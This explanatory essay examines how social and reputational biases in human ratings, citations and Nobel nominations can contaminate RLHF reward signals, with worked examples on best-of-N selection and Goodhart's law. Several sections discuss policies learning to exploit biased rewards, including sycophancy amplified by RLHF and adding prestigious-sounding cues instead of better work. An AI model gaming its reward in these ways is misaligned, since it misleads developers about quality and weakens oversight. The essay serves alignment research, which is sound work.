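# Social and reputational bias in human quality judgments used as AI training rewards

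## How human judgments become training rewards

Developers train AI models partly on human judgments of quality, such as which of two answers a person prefers, how often scientists cite a paper, or whether a user presses a heart under a reply. These judgments also depend on things other than quality. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent one finance manuscript to reviewers under different authors' names. About 23% recommended rejection when they saw a Nobel laureate's name, compared with about 65% when they saw an unknown researcher's. A model trained on such judgments could learn the effect of the name along with that of the manuscript. Whether it does depends partly on how developers use the judgments in training.

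### From a choice to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with raters, the people whose scores or choices become training data. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one, usually on a scale. Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Most developers then keep only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. Meta used the strength of preferences for its Llama 2 model but stopped for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. The preferred answer may also be incorrect, since a rater given two wrong answers picks the less bad one.

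People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to the choices they have collected. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. The usual formula, which Lambert derives in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the textbook, comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and links the scores to the raters' choices:

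P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)), or about 75%, that a rater prefers A. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 would give the same 75%, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. Here, the penalty is about 0.29 if the rater chose A and about 1.39 if the rater chose B. If three raters in four choose A, a difference of about 1.1 fits their choices best.

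The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score and doesn't record why raters chose it. If A and B were equally good, but three in four raters chose A because it was longer, the best-fitting gap between their scores would still be 1.1. The model treats choices as noisy readings of a hidden strength, so anything that consistently sways raters is counted as part of that strength.

The last step is to train the policy, the model being improved, to earn high scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates them according to its reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A reward signal is any number or preference that training pushes the model to increase, and OpenAI combines several, for correctness, helpfulness,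 safety and whether users like the answer. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as. No rater needs to read the responses at this stage, because the reward model's score stands in for the raters' judgments, including the effects of whatever swayed them.

### Other verdicts in the rater's place

Lambert estimates that collecting human preferences well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and many teams use cheaper sources, such as votes that users cast for free. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart that people can attach to its chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so the team oversampled them to make up 10% of a million-example dataset. It then trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart.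 That estimate became a reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). The team chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether users were still active in their second week. That is a sensible reason for a company, but people return to a chatbot for many reasons besides good answers.

Judgments of scientific work can become training rewards in the same way. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) pairs research ideas, labels the one in each pair that drew more citations, and trains a judge model on the pairs to serve as the reward. Review scores and publication decisions can be converted into pairs just as easily, by matching an accepted paper with a rejected one or a paper that scored 8 with one that scored 5. Prizes can be converted too, by matching the winner with the nominees who lost.

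An AI judge is a language model that a developer asks to score or compare pieces of work in place of a human rater. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that instructs such judges to ignore the order and length of the two answers and not to "favor certain names of the assistants."

### Contamination

A non-quality factor is anything that changes a verdict while the work itself stays the same, such as order, length or names. Contamination is the systematic part of a verdict that comes from these factors.

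The word "systematic" matters in that definition because averaging many ratings doesn't remove a systematic error. Some disagreement between raters is random, as when one is tired or another misreads a line, and averaging shrinks these errors because they point in all directions. Suppose that ratings of one essay on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a famous byline adds half a point. The half point is hard to detect in a single rating. In the average of 400 independent ratings, the random error falls to about 0.1 points (2 divided by the square root of 400), but the byline still adds half a point. So a developer who collects more data of the same kind gets a reward model that reflects the contamination more precisely.

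*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction between random and systematic error for a procedure that consults a fallible human. Sampling enough answers can correct for random noise, but where the human is systematically wrong, the procedure has to use different questions.

Whether a bias is systematic can depend on who the raters are. Suppose every rater mildly favors authors from their own country, a case of homophily, the tendency to favor people like oneself. If the pool has equal numbers of raters from each author's country, every author gets about the same help and the effect roughly cancels. But if most of the raters come from one country, authors from that country get more help than the others, and the bias contaminates the rewards.

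Some non-quality factors are features of the answer itself. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits, flattery of the user's opinions, and prefix bias, the outsized influence of an answer's opening on the rater's choice. These don't quite fit the definition, since a longer answer is a different text. They count as non-quality factors when they don't change what the answer gets right and wrong, but this isn't always easy to judge, because a longer explanation is sometimes a better one.

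Other factors concern the author's name, institution, country, gender and past prizes. Experimenters can vary these while keeping the text identical, which makes their effects much easier to isolate. A rater who compares two unsigned answers from the same model has no name to react to, so these factors enter training rewards mainly through citations, review scores and prizes, where the authors are people with names and careers.

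The remaining influences come from the setting, such as the order in which a rater sees the candidates or the ratings other people have already given. The setting also affects user votes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot already in public use, reports that people typically press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. Reward models trained on such signals also put too much weight on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

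### The Matthew effect and blind review

Sociologists were studying one of these factors by the 1960s. Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) defines the Matthew effect as the tendency of scientists of great repute to receive a lot of recognition for particular contributions, while scientists who have not yet made their mark receive little or none. Merton had introduced the term in a 1968 paper, naming it after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. His evidence came largely from interviews with Nobel laureates that Harriet Zuckerman conducted in the early 1960s, and he later conceded that the 1968 paper should have appeared under both names.

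The laureates' testimony carries some weight because they were describing a bias in their own favor. But it is still testimony, and Merton saw that the claim requires comparing contributions of the same or nearly the same quality. Joint papers come close to that. Merton cites two that the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist John Hubby published back to back in one journal issue. Hubby was senior author of one, and Lewontin, who was then much better known among population geneticists, was senior author of the other. Lewontin's paper gathered about 525 citations and Hubby's about 310. Both men attributed the gap to the Matthew effect. But Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it, so readers may have had more use for Lewontin's.

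Status bias means judging the same work more favorably because its author or institution is well regarded. The Matthew effect is broader because Merton ties it to cumulative advantage, in which early recognition brings resources and opportunities that lead to further recognition. A citation count today may therefore partly reflect who was already famous ten years ago.

Some journals and conferences hide authors' names from reviewers to limit the influence of reputation. In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names but authors do not see the reviewers'. In double-blind review, neither side sees the other's names. Computer science conferences use both practices, and *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares conferences that follow one or the other. Even in double-blind review, a reviewer may find out who wrote a paper by searching for its title online, so Huber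 and colleagues kept their manuscript off the internet until they had their data. Hiding names also does not remove biases unrelated to the author's identity, such as the effects of a polished tone or a favorable place in the review order. When review scores are used as training data, those from single-blind review leave room for status bias, and those from double-blind review leave less. Citations cannot be blinded, because whoever cites a paper can see who wrote it.

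### The Alignment Project's statement of the problem

AI safety researchers treat social and reputational bias as part of a broader problem they call systematic human error. The fullest statement of this problem is *Cognitive science*, from UK AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people want and keeping them under control. *Cognitive science* starts from the fact that developers use human preferences as training signals, and lists reasons why people might introduce systematic error into them: idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning, and moral blind spots. It then asks how to design evaluation to minimize that error.

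The statement assumes that a model produces text, code or actions whose true quality someone could in principle know, even if nobody can see it right away. It also assumes that human raters express preferences about these outputs, with or without a level of confidence, and that the model knows more about the task than the raters or any AI assistants that help them. The problem is how developers can use these raters' judgments to train the model to produce outputs that really are good. The Alignment Project calls this a mechanism design problem, which means finding rules under which fallible people's choices produce a sound result.

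Without the assumption about true quality, one can report that raters favor famous names but can't call that an error. The assumption is easy to grant for computer code that either runs or fails, and harder for a novel or a film. The assumption that the model surpasses its raters also matters. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which looks ahead to AI agents doing safety research, warns that optimization pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, an error rate measured on ordinary work will understate the error rate on work that a model has optimized for approval.

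As early as 2019, Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed experiments on human judges and named in-group bias among the reasons not to trust people's direct answers. The Alignment Project credits its list of sub-problems to the thinking in that paper. More recently, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, listed "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision and called the cognitive and social properties of these judgments "strikingly under-examined".

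The sub-problems fit bias from names and reputations rather poorly. One is whether to give more weight to confident raters, but a reviewer swayed by a famous name may feel no less confident. Another is whether to pool many raters, which reduces random error but not a bias they share. A third is whether raters should discuss their preferences first. The Alignment Project points to evidence that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy, but discussion also exposes each rater to the others' verdicts, which are a factor other than quality. The list does not include hiding the maker's name, the remedy that peer review settled on, presumably because the statement concerns model outputs rather than papers by people.

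Status bias is easier to deal with than most human error because researchers know where to look for it. They can change the famous name on a piece of work, leave the work itself alone, and measure how much the verdict changes. UK AISI's post on dodging systematic errors deals with the hard case, in which people are wrong on some small fraction of questions and nobody knows which. It leaves errors in known places to "other means".

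## When a biased judgment can be exploited

A famous name can add half a point to a review score without giving an AI model any way to profit from it. To exploit a non-quality factor is to raise reward through that factor instead of through better work. Whether a model can do this depends on more than the size of the bias, as a simple formula shows:

r = q + βs + noise

Here r is the verdict that becomes the reward, q is the quality of the work, and s measures some factor other than quality, such as how prestigious the author seems. The coefficient β is the number of points that one unit of s adds to the verdict. A name swap, which puts different names on the same work and compares the verdicts, estimates β because it changes s and leaves q unchanged. The noise is random variation between raters.

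Averaging more ratings reduces the noise but does not reduce βs, such as the half point for a famous byline in the earlier example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace this kind of shift through the stages of RLHF. The effect they study, that stressful working conditions change raters' preferences, is still a hypothesis, but the algebra applies to any influence that raters share. Suppose the influence is present in 20% of comparisons, where it raises the chance of choosing answer A over answer B by 15 percentage points. A choice that would have been 50–50 becomes 53–47 overall, however many raters there are. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives A a reward about 0.12 higher than B's, when the two should have tied.

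Training the policy can turn this small lead into a large change in behavior. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the bias multiplies the odds of A relative to B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. This is about 3.3 when λ = 0.1.

Raters who work under the same conditions also tend to agree for reasons unrelated to the answers, which makes the shift harder to measure. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

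### Picking the best of 16 outputs

Suppose a policy writes 16 outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This is best-of-N selection, a simple way of optimizing against a reward. Suppose also that q and s vary independently from output to output, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that β is 0.3, and that there is no noise.

The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with an unbiased judge would raise quality by 1.77 units. The biased judge ranks outputs by q + 0.3s, which has a variance of 1 + 0.3² = 1.09 and a standard deviation of about 1.04. The winner's reward is therefore about 1.84 above the mean on average. Quality accounts for 1/1.09 of the variance and the same share of the winner's lead, so the expected gain in quality is 1.84/1.09, or about 1.69, which is about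 4% less than with an unbiased judge.

If the policy varies s three times as widely and the judge stays the same, the variance of the reward rises to 1 + 0.3² × 3² = 1.81, and quality accounts for only 1/1.81 of it, or about 55%.

| | Rise in quality (q) | Rise in s | Rise in reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| β = 0.3, s varies as much as q | 1.69 | 0.51 | 1.84 |
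| β = 0.3, s varies three times as much | 1.31 | 3.54 | 2.38 |

The reward is highest in the last row, where quality is lowest, so a developer who watched only the reward would think that case had gone best. Nearly half of the reward gained in that case comes from s. The value of β is the same in both biased cases, so a name swap would show the same bias in both. An effect that is harmless among human authors, who can't do much about their own prestige, may cause problems when a model can vary the factor freely.

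Even in the last row, the selected output is better than average. With 1,000 outputs instead of 16, quality would rise by 2.41 out of a possible 3.24, so harder selection still helps. This result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a reward equal to the true goal plus an error and finds only weak harm when the errors are normal. But when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, maximizing the reward harms the goal. The example also assumes that q and s are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect as long as both the goal and the error have thin tails.

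*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves, without assuming a particular distribution, that best-of-N selection makes a behavior more common when it is overrepresented among the starting model's highest-reward outputs. The larger N is, the more the very highest-reward outputs count. The paper tests this on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user leans toward a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models scored agreeing with the user above correcting them on average. Selecting the best of N made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The experiment doesn't involve authors' names, but the theorem applies to any feature of an output.

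### Four conditions for exploitation

Training can exploit a bias only if the judge can detect the biasing factor or something that stands in for it. The judge is whatever assigns the reward during training, usually a reward model or an AI judge. If two outputs differ only in ways the judge can't detect, they earn the same reward and training can't favor either. A reward model that reads unsigned text can't respond to the author's name, but it can respond to a topic or a turn of phrase that often accompanies well-known names.

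The policy also has to be able to change the factor. If s is the same for all 16 outputs, it adds the same amount to every reward and doesn't affect which output scores highest. A model that writes papers can't gain a Nobel Prize through its writing, but it can pick a fashionable topic, cite prominent people or imitate the prose of a leading laboratory. For a behavior that is either present or absent, Shapira and colleagues show that the change from training is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model shows the behavior, so selection can't change a behavior that the model never or always shows.

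Third, a factor can be exploited only if its effect survives averaging across raters. National favoritism roughly cancels when the pool of raters is evenly mixed, as in the earlier example, but influences that reach all raters at once don't. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that priming people about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences about its behavior. A developer who gives every rater the same briefing could therefore shift all of them in the same direction.

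Finally, the factor has to be easier to raise than quality per point of reward. One unit of s adds only β points, so at β = 0.3 raising s is the easier route if a unit of s is less than 30% as difficult to gain as a unit of quality. For a policy, the difficulty is roughly how hard the change is to find in training and how heavily the drift penalty counts against it. In the best-of-16 example, s became easy to raise when the policy began to vary it widely, because outputs with a high s were no longer unusual. Difficulty is a matter of degree, and a policy will often raise both s and quality.

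*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when people gain more from gaming an evaluation than from doing the work it is meant to reward. In its example, a student is graded on a test and on homework. Studying improves both scores, cheating improves only the test, and copying answers improves only the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 5 points to one. The student can get the same scores as an hour of studying from 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, with 0.2 hours left over, so no weighting of the two scores makes studying the best choice. If cheating and copying add only 3 points an hour, the replacement takes 1.33 hours, and a teacher who balances the weights properly can get the student to study full time.

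Studying is the better strategy in the second case, even though it is the slower way to raise either score alone. This supports combining several rewards, since better work may raise all of them while a trick raises only one. The argument fails if the same trick works on every reward. For example, a prestigious style might do so if all the judges learned from the same reviewers.

Rewarding a mere cue can occasionally improve quality. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define gaming as a response that raises the score but not the underlying quality, and improvement as one that raises both. They give the example of an employer who favors programmers with many open-source contributions. This rule produces better programmers if contributing builds skill, but extra contributions add nothing if skill merely leads people to contribute. Even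 in the second case, quality can rise if improving the skill and the cue together takes less effort than raising the cue alone. For example, training a model to sound like a careful laboratory might lead it to run more checks, if that is the easiest way to sound like one. But Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule to bring about improvement is as hard as identifying which features cause quality. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) adds that classifiers built on causal features keep their errors bounded as people adapt, while classifiers that use spurious correlations risk being gamed.

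### Hiding the name from the reward model

Deleting authors' names before training the reward model doesn't remove status bias from the scores if reviewers saw the names when they gave them. The scores already include the names' effect, and the reward model will learn to predict that effect from whatever else in the text is associated with the names.

Suppose half the papers in a dataset come from famous laboratories, and a famous name adds half a point to a paper's score. A certain phrase appears in 60% of the famous laboratories' papers and in 20% of the others, and it has nothing to do with quality. A paper with the phrase then has a 75% chance of coming from a famous laboratory, and a paper without it has a 33% chance. If the names are deleted, a reward model trained to predict the scores as accurately as possible will still score papers with the phrase about 0.21 points higher on average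 (half a point times the difference of 42 percentage points).

Deleting the name may even make the bias easier to exploit, because a policy can easily add a phrase but can't become a famous laboratory. In this example, it would be better to keep the names while training the reward model, then attach the same name to every output it scores. The reward model could then attribute the half point to the name rather than the phrase, and the name wouldn't favor any output. This works only if the names capture everything about the authors that swayed the reviewers. Removing one cue can also make a reward model rely more on another.

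Double-blind review avoids this problem because the half point never enters the score, unless the reviewer guesses the author.

### Reputation as evidence

The strongest objection to treating reputation as contamination is that it is evidence of a paper's quality. Reading a paper gives an imperfect estimate of its quality, and people who have done good work before are more likely to have done it again. When a person's group or standing does predict quality, a judge who ignores it will make more mistakes. Economists call using such evidence accurate statistical discrimination.

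Heesen (2017) models the argument mathematically in *When journal editors play favorites*. An editor wants to publish only the best papers and receives an unbiased but imprecise review of each. The editor knows the average quality of some authors' work but not of others'. For an author the editor knows, the best estimate of a paper's quality is a weighted average of the review and the author's track record. For an unknown author, the field's average quality replaces the track record.

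*On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, a reply to Heesen, gives a numerical example. The field's average quality is 0. Authors' averages, the quality of each author's papers around that average, and the errors in reviews all have a standard deviation of 1. If a paper by an unknown author gets a review score of 3, the editor should estimate its quality at 2, because a score that high is probably partly luck. With the same score, the estimate should be 2.5 if the editor knows that the author's papers average 2, and 1.5 if they average 0.

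If the editor accepts papers with an estimate above 2, 5.1% of papers by known authors get in, compared with 4.2% of papers by unknown authors. Known authors are no better on average in the model, but the editor has more information about them and can pick out their best papers more reliably. Their accepted papers are also slightly better than those by unknown authors, with an average quality of about 2.51 compared with 2.47.

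But the reply shows that the editor could get the same precision by adding a reviewer. In its example, one review plus a known author's track record gives exactly as precise an estimate as two reviews for an unknown author. A developer who wants accurate labels could therefore buy more reviews instead of showing reviewers the authors' names.

Information about the producer can also matter when raters judge AI behavior. Dandekar and colleagues describe a rater who compares a short route for a self-driving car along the edge of a cliff with a longer, safer route. The short route is better only if the car can follow it perfectly, because a mistake would be disastrous. A rater with accurate beliefs about the car's abilities gives more useful preferences than one who assumes it drives perfectly.

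The objection holds in the best-of-16 example if the verdict includes noise with a standard deviation of 1 and s has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Choosing the highest-scoring output then gains 1.25 units of quality with an unbiased judge and 1.31 with a judge whose β is 0.3. The biased judge chooses better because s provides some of the information about quality that the noise hides.

### Goodhart's law

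But a cue can stop being informative once a model is rewarded for producing it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any pattern found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the better-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

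Reputation predicts quality among human authors because they mostly earned it with earlier work. A policy rewarded for signs of reputation can produce them without that work. In the noisy example, suppose training breaks the correlation between s and quality and lets s vary three times as widely. The gain from the same biased judge then falls from 1.31, which was above the unbiased judge's 1.25, to 1.05.

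*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. The simplest is regressional, where choosing the highest score also selects for whatever error the score contains. Another is the cobra effect, where an agent finds and changes another cause of the score that was constant or unobserved in the original data. It is named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Status bias can work in both ways, since a policy may produce outputs with a high s by chance or learn to produce them because they score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an early example for reward models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

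*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the apparently easy remedy for regressional errors as ["just use Bayes"]: the judge should expect a very high score to be partly error and discount it. In the last row of the best-of-16 table, that means dividing each reward by 1.81 to get the expected quality. This leaves the order of the 16 rewards unchanged, so the developer picks the same output but expects less of it. To pick a better one, the developer has to measure s separately and subtract βs.

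A cue that people can manipulate can still be worth using in a judgment, despite Goodhart's law. Frankel and Kartik model a decision-maker who relies on data that people can alter, some more easily than others. The more the decision depends on the data, the more people alter them and the less informative they become. In one illustration, the best weight on the data is 1 when nobody manipulates them. If the decision-maker keeps updating the weight as people respond, it settles at 0.7. The best policy is to commit to a lower weight, such as 0.6, because the loss from underusing the data is smaller than the gain from reducing manipulation.

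Frankel and Kartik also describe a case, based on Michael Spence's 1973 work on signaling, in which the cue remains fully informative because better candidates can always increase it more easily than worse ones can. A scientific prize comes fairly close to this case, since it is hard to win without good work, but a prestigious-sounding phrase is as easy to add to a bad paper as to a good one. The objection is therefore much stronger for real reputations than for the textual stand-ins a reward model is likely to learn.

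Some of this dispute is about values, which measuring quality can't settle. Heesen accepts that using an author's track record can improve a journal but argues that it still wrongs the authors it puts at a disadvantage. The rest is empirical: how well standing predicts quality among people, whether raters give it more weight than it deserves, and whether its stand-ins still track quality in a model's outputs after training. A name swap shows how much weight raters give to a name, but to tell whether they overrate famous authors, researchers also need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the authors' fame. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, warn that economists can mistake the effects of false beliefs about a group for dislike of the group or for accurate inference. Fewer than 7% of the empirical studies they reviewed, from 1990 to 2018,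 considered false beliefs.

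## What the Nobel nomination archives show

The Nobel Prizes are among the prizes that developers could turn into training data. Their archives hold the nominations as well as the names of the winners, so researchers can look closely at how the winners were chosen. A Scandinavian committee invites people to nominate, the nominators propose candidates, and the committee assesses the candidates and recommends a winner.

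In chemistry, the permanent right to nominate belongs to members of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, members of the chemistry and physics committees, laureates in both fields, and chemistry professors in the Nordic countries (Seeman, Amaya and Restrepo, 2025, *How the Nobel Committee for Chemistry Has Shaped the Nobel Prize*). The Academy also invites nominations from professors from at least six other universities and any other scientists it chooses, and its members take the final vote.

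The Nobel Foundation keeps nominations secret for 50 years, so researchers work from old files. They can only observe what nominators and committees did, and can't test whether the same work would have been judged differently under another name.

### Nominating compatriots

In *Effects of homophily and academic reputation in the nomination and selection*, Gallotti and De Domenico (2019) reconstructed the Nobel nomination records from 1901 to 1965, which cover almost 12,000 people and 17,000 nominations. The share of nominations that stayed within a country was 38 percentage points higher than chance would produce, given how many nominations each country made and received (a modularity of 0.38).

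American nominators made 814 nominations for the physics prize and gave 632 of them (78%) to Americans, according to Physics Today's *The international aspirations of the Nobel Prize* (2017). German nominators chose Germans 54% of the time. *The Geography of Nobel Prize Selection* (2026), a preprint covering 8,134 people and five prizes from 1901 to 1975, reports that nominators chose compatriots 4.85 times as often as expected.

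The two network studies give different explanations for the concentration of prizes in a few countries. Gallotti and De Domenico attribute much of it to who was invited to nominate. Only 114 Russians served as nominators, less than a tenth of the number of Americans, Germans or French, and as nominators came from fewer countries, nominees did too. The preprint describes the pool of nominators as geographically diverse and attributes the concentration to whom they chose to nominate. The two explanations are partly compatible, because if nominators strongly prefer compatriots, the mix of countries among the nominators will largely determine the mix among the nominees. Countries were never evenly represented in the pool, so national favoritism didn't cancel out.

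Nominating a compatriot isn't necessarily favoritism, though, because nominators usually know the work done in their own country better. According to *Physics Today*, the committees invited foreign nominators partly to hear about good candidates from around the world, so a nominator who named a compatriot may have been doing what the committee wanted. The compatriot may also deserve the prize. Von der Heyden, Heinze and colleagues (2025), in *Decline of German and rise of North-American hegemony in science*, give the example of Henri Poincaré, who looked like a French favorite but also had nominators in ten other countries.

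The First World War provides better evidence of bias, because it changed relations between countries much faster than it changed anyone's scientific record. In 1915 and 1916, every German nomination for the physics prize went to a German. From 1916 to 1920, nominators from the Allied countries chose only two scientists from the Central powers, Johannes Stark and Albert Einstein. Max Planck had previously had support on both sides of the Atlantic, but now only nominators from the Central powers and neutral countries backed him. His earlier work had not changed, so this is about as close as the archives come to a name swap. *Universalism and particularism in the recommendations of the nobel prize for science* (Ko, Jang and Yang, 2024) reports that political, military and colonial factors influenced nominations between countries up to 1970.

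Von der Heyden and colleagues found that almost half of all physics and chemistry nominations from 1901 to 1969 stayed within the nominator's country or institution. The share didn't differ significantly between war and peace, so hostility doesn't explain the ordinary level of own-country nominations. Scientists at the Rockefeller Institute gave 51% of their nominations to colleagues there, compared with 44% at Caltech and 10% at MIT. Scientists at MIT presumably knew their colleagues' work as well as those at Caltech did, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though Caltech may have had more scientists worth nominating.

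Favoritism in nominations also didn't lead directly to prizes. In the same study, nominees working in Germany or the United States were 5 and 4 percentage points more likely to win than nominees elsewhere. But after allowing for the nominee's country, nominations made by Germans and Americans were 4 and 3 points less likely to succeed than other people's. These nominators may have set a lower bar for compatriots, or the committees may have discounted their support. Either way, training pairs made from winners and losing nominees would miss part of the bias, because they leave out people whom nobody nominated.

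### Differences between fields

The nomination archives only partly support the idea that favoritism is stronger where quality is harder to check. Physics and literature fit the idea, since a physicist can often point to a measurement that other laboratories have repeated, while a novelist can't. In *The Geography of Nobel Prize Selection*, nominators for the literature prize chose compatriots 8.58 times as often as expected, compared with 3.01 times in physics. Gallotti and De Domenico found the lowest modularity in physics, at 0.28, and the highest in literature, at 0.44. But medicine had the same modularity as literature, and the figure for peace, which probably has the vaguest standard of all, was 0.32, slightly below chemistry at 0.34.

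Neither measure is well suited to comparing fields. Ko and colleagues note that modularity has a different maximum in each network, so researchers should divide by that maximum before comparing. Their medicine data also stopped in 1953, while their physics and chemistry data ran to 1970, so differences between fields may partly reflect differences between periods.

The ratios in the preprint have a similar problem. If nominators choosing at random would pick compatriots 10% of the time, a ratio of 8.58 means that 86% of nominations go to compatriots. If they would pick compatriots 30% of the time, a ratio of 3.01 means 90%, and the ratio cannot exceed 3.33. A field in which a few large countries supply most of the candidates will therefore have a low ratio even if nearly everyone nominates a compatriot.

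Literature differs from physics in other ways too. Nominators can't easily judge a novel in a language they don't read, which would keep nominations within countries even if everyone agreed on what makes a good novel. Literature nominations are also not always independent. *The enactment of physician-authors in Nobel Prize nominations* describes campaigns in which numerous letters of endorsement followed a long nomination. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that there is more favoritism where quality is harder to check.

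### Nominations by women and men

To study gender, Gallotti and De Domenico took the 15,668 nominations for which they knew the gender of both the nominator and the nominee. They kept the record of who nominated whom fixed and shuffled the genders among the people 100,000 times to see what the counts would look like if gender made no difference.

| | Actual nominations | Average after shuffling |
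|---|---|---|
| Women nominating women | 56 | 11.6 |
| Women nominating men | 173 | 217 |
| Men nominating women | 740 | 784 |
| Men nominating men | 14,699 | 14,655 |

The differences are about 13 standard deviations, so chance can't explain them. Gallotti and De Domenico call the effect symmetrical because each same-gender count is about 44 higher than expected, but the two effects are very different as proportions. Women gave 24% of their nominations to women, compared with about 5% after shuffling, while men gave 4.8% of theirs to women, compared with 5.1% after shuffling. Women's much stronger preference had little effect on the total because they were only 1.8% of nominators.

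Differences between fields may explain part of the pattern. If women nominated mostly for prizes with more female candidates, they would have named more women even without preferring them. Shuffling genders across the whole network would not control for this.

### Endorsement by a laureate

Status seems to have mattered more than gender once a candidate had been nominated. Gallotti and De Domenico found that nominees who had a laureate among their nominators in their first year were, on average, 250% more likely to win than nominees who did not. Nominees with a laureate's support also tended to have more nominations, so the study compared nominees with similar numbers. On average, a nominee without a laureate's support needed about 2.75 times as many first-year nominations to have the same chance as a nominee with it, or about 11 nominations instead of 4.

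A second test is less convincing. The largest connected part of the nomination network contained 363 laureates, compared with an average of about 314 when the prizes were randomly reassigned 50,000 times. Gallotti and De Domenico take this as evidence that laureates' endorsements influence the committee. But winners averaged five nominations, compared with two for other nominees, and could make nominations themselves after winning. Both facts would connect laureates to the rest of the network even if the committee ignored who had endorsed them.

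The comparison of first-year nominations isn't open to that objection, but laureates' better judgment could also explain its result. They know their fields well and may recognize important work earlier than others do. A committee that gives their opinions more weight would then be using reputation as evidence, much as Heesen's editor does. The chemist Leopold Ružička, a laureate who belonged to neither the committee nor the Academy, nominated 18 people, of whom 14 eventually won. According to Seeman and colleagues, half of all chemistry nominators never named a winner. Ružička's record could reflect excellent judgment, but it could also reflect a committee that tended to follow his recommendations.

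Some laureates had more direct influence. The most frequent chemistry nominators, Hans von Euler-Chelpin and Theodor Svedberg, were laureates and committee members. Svante Arrhenius, another laureate, sat on the physics committee and had great influence over the chemistry prize. In the first two decades, 8 of his 10 nominees won. Such a supporter's vote or lobbying inside the institution may contribute more to a candidate's win than the prestige of the endorsement.

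Telling good judgment from influence would again require an independent measure of quality. Later citations aren't independent, because winning a Nobel Prize can attract them. The archives do show that committees didn't just count nominations. Christopher Ingold received 112 nominations from 78 people and never won the chemistry prize, while Francis Aston, Arthur Harden and Harold Urey each won it with a single nomination.

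### How early dominance can last

Gallotti and De Domenico also built a model of how nominators weigh merit against similarity. A nominator supports a candidate if

Bq + (1 − B)s ≥ H

Here q is the candidate's merit, a random number between 0 and 1, and s is the similarity between candidate and nominator. H is the threshold for a nomination. B is the weight on merit, and if B is 1, only merit counts.

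In one version, candidates are men or women, and s is 1 if the candidate has the same gender as the nominator and 0 otherwise. With B = 0.2 and H = 0.18, a candidate of the nominator's own gender scores at least 0.8 and always passes. A candidate of the other gender scores 0.2q and passes only if their merit, q, is at least 0.9, so the nominator supports only the best tenth of that group.

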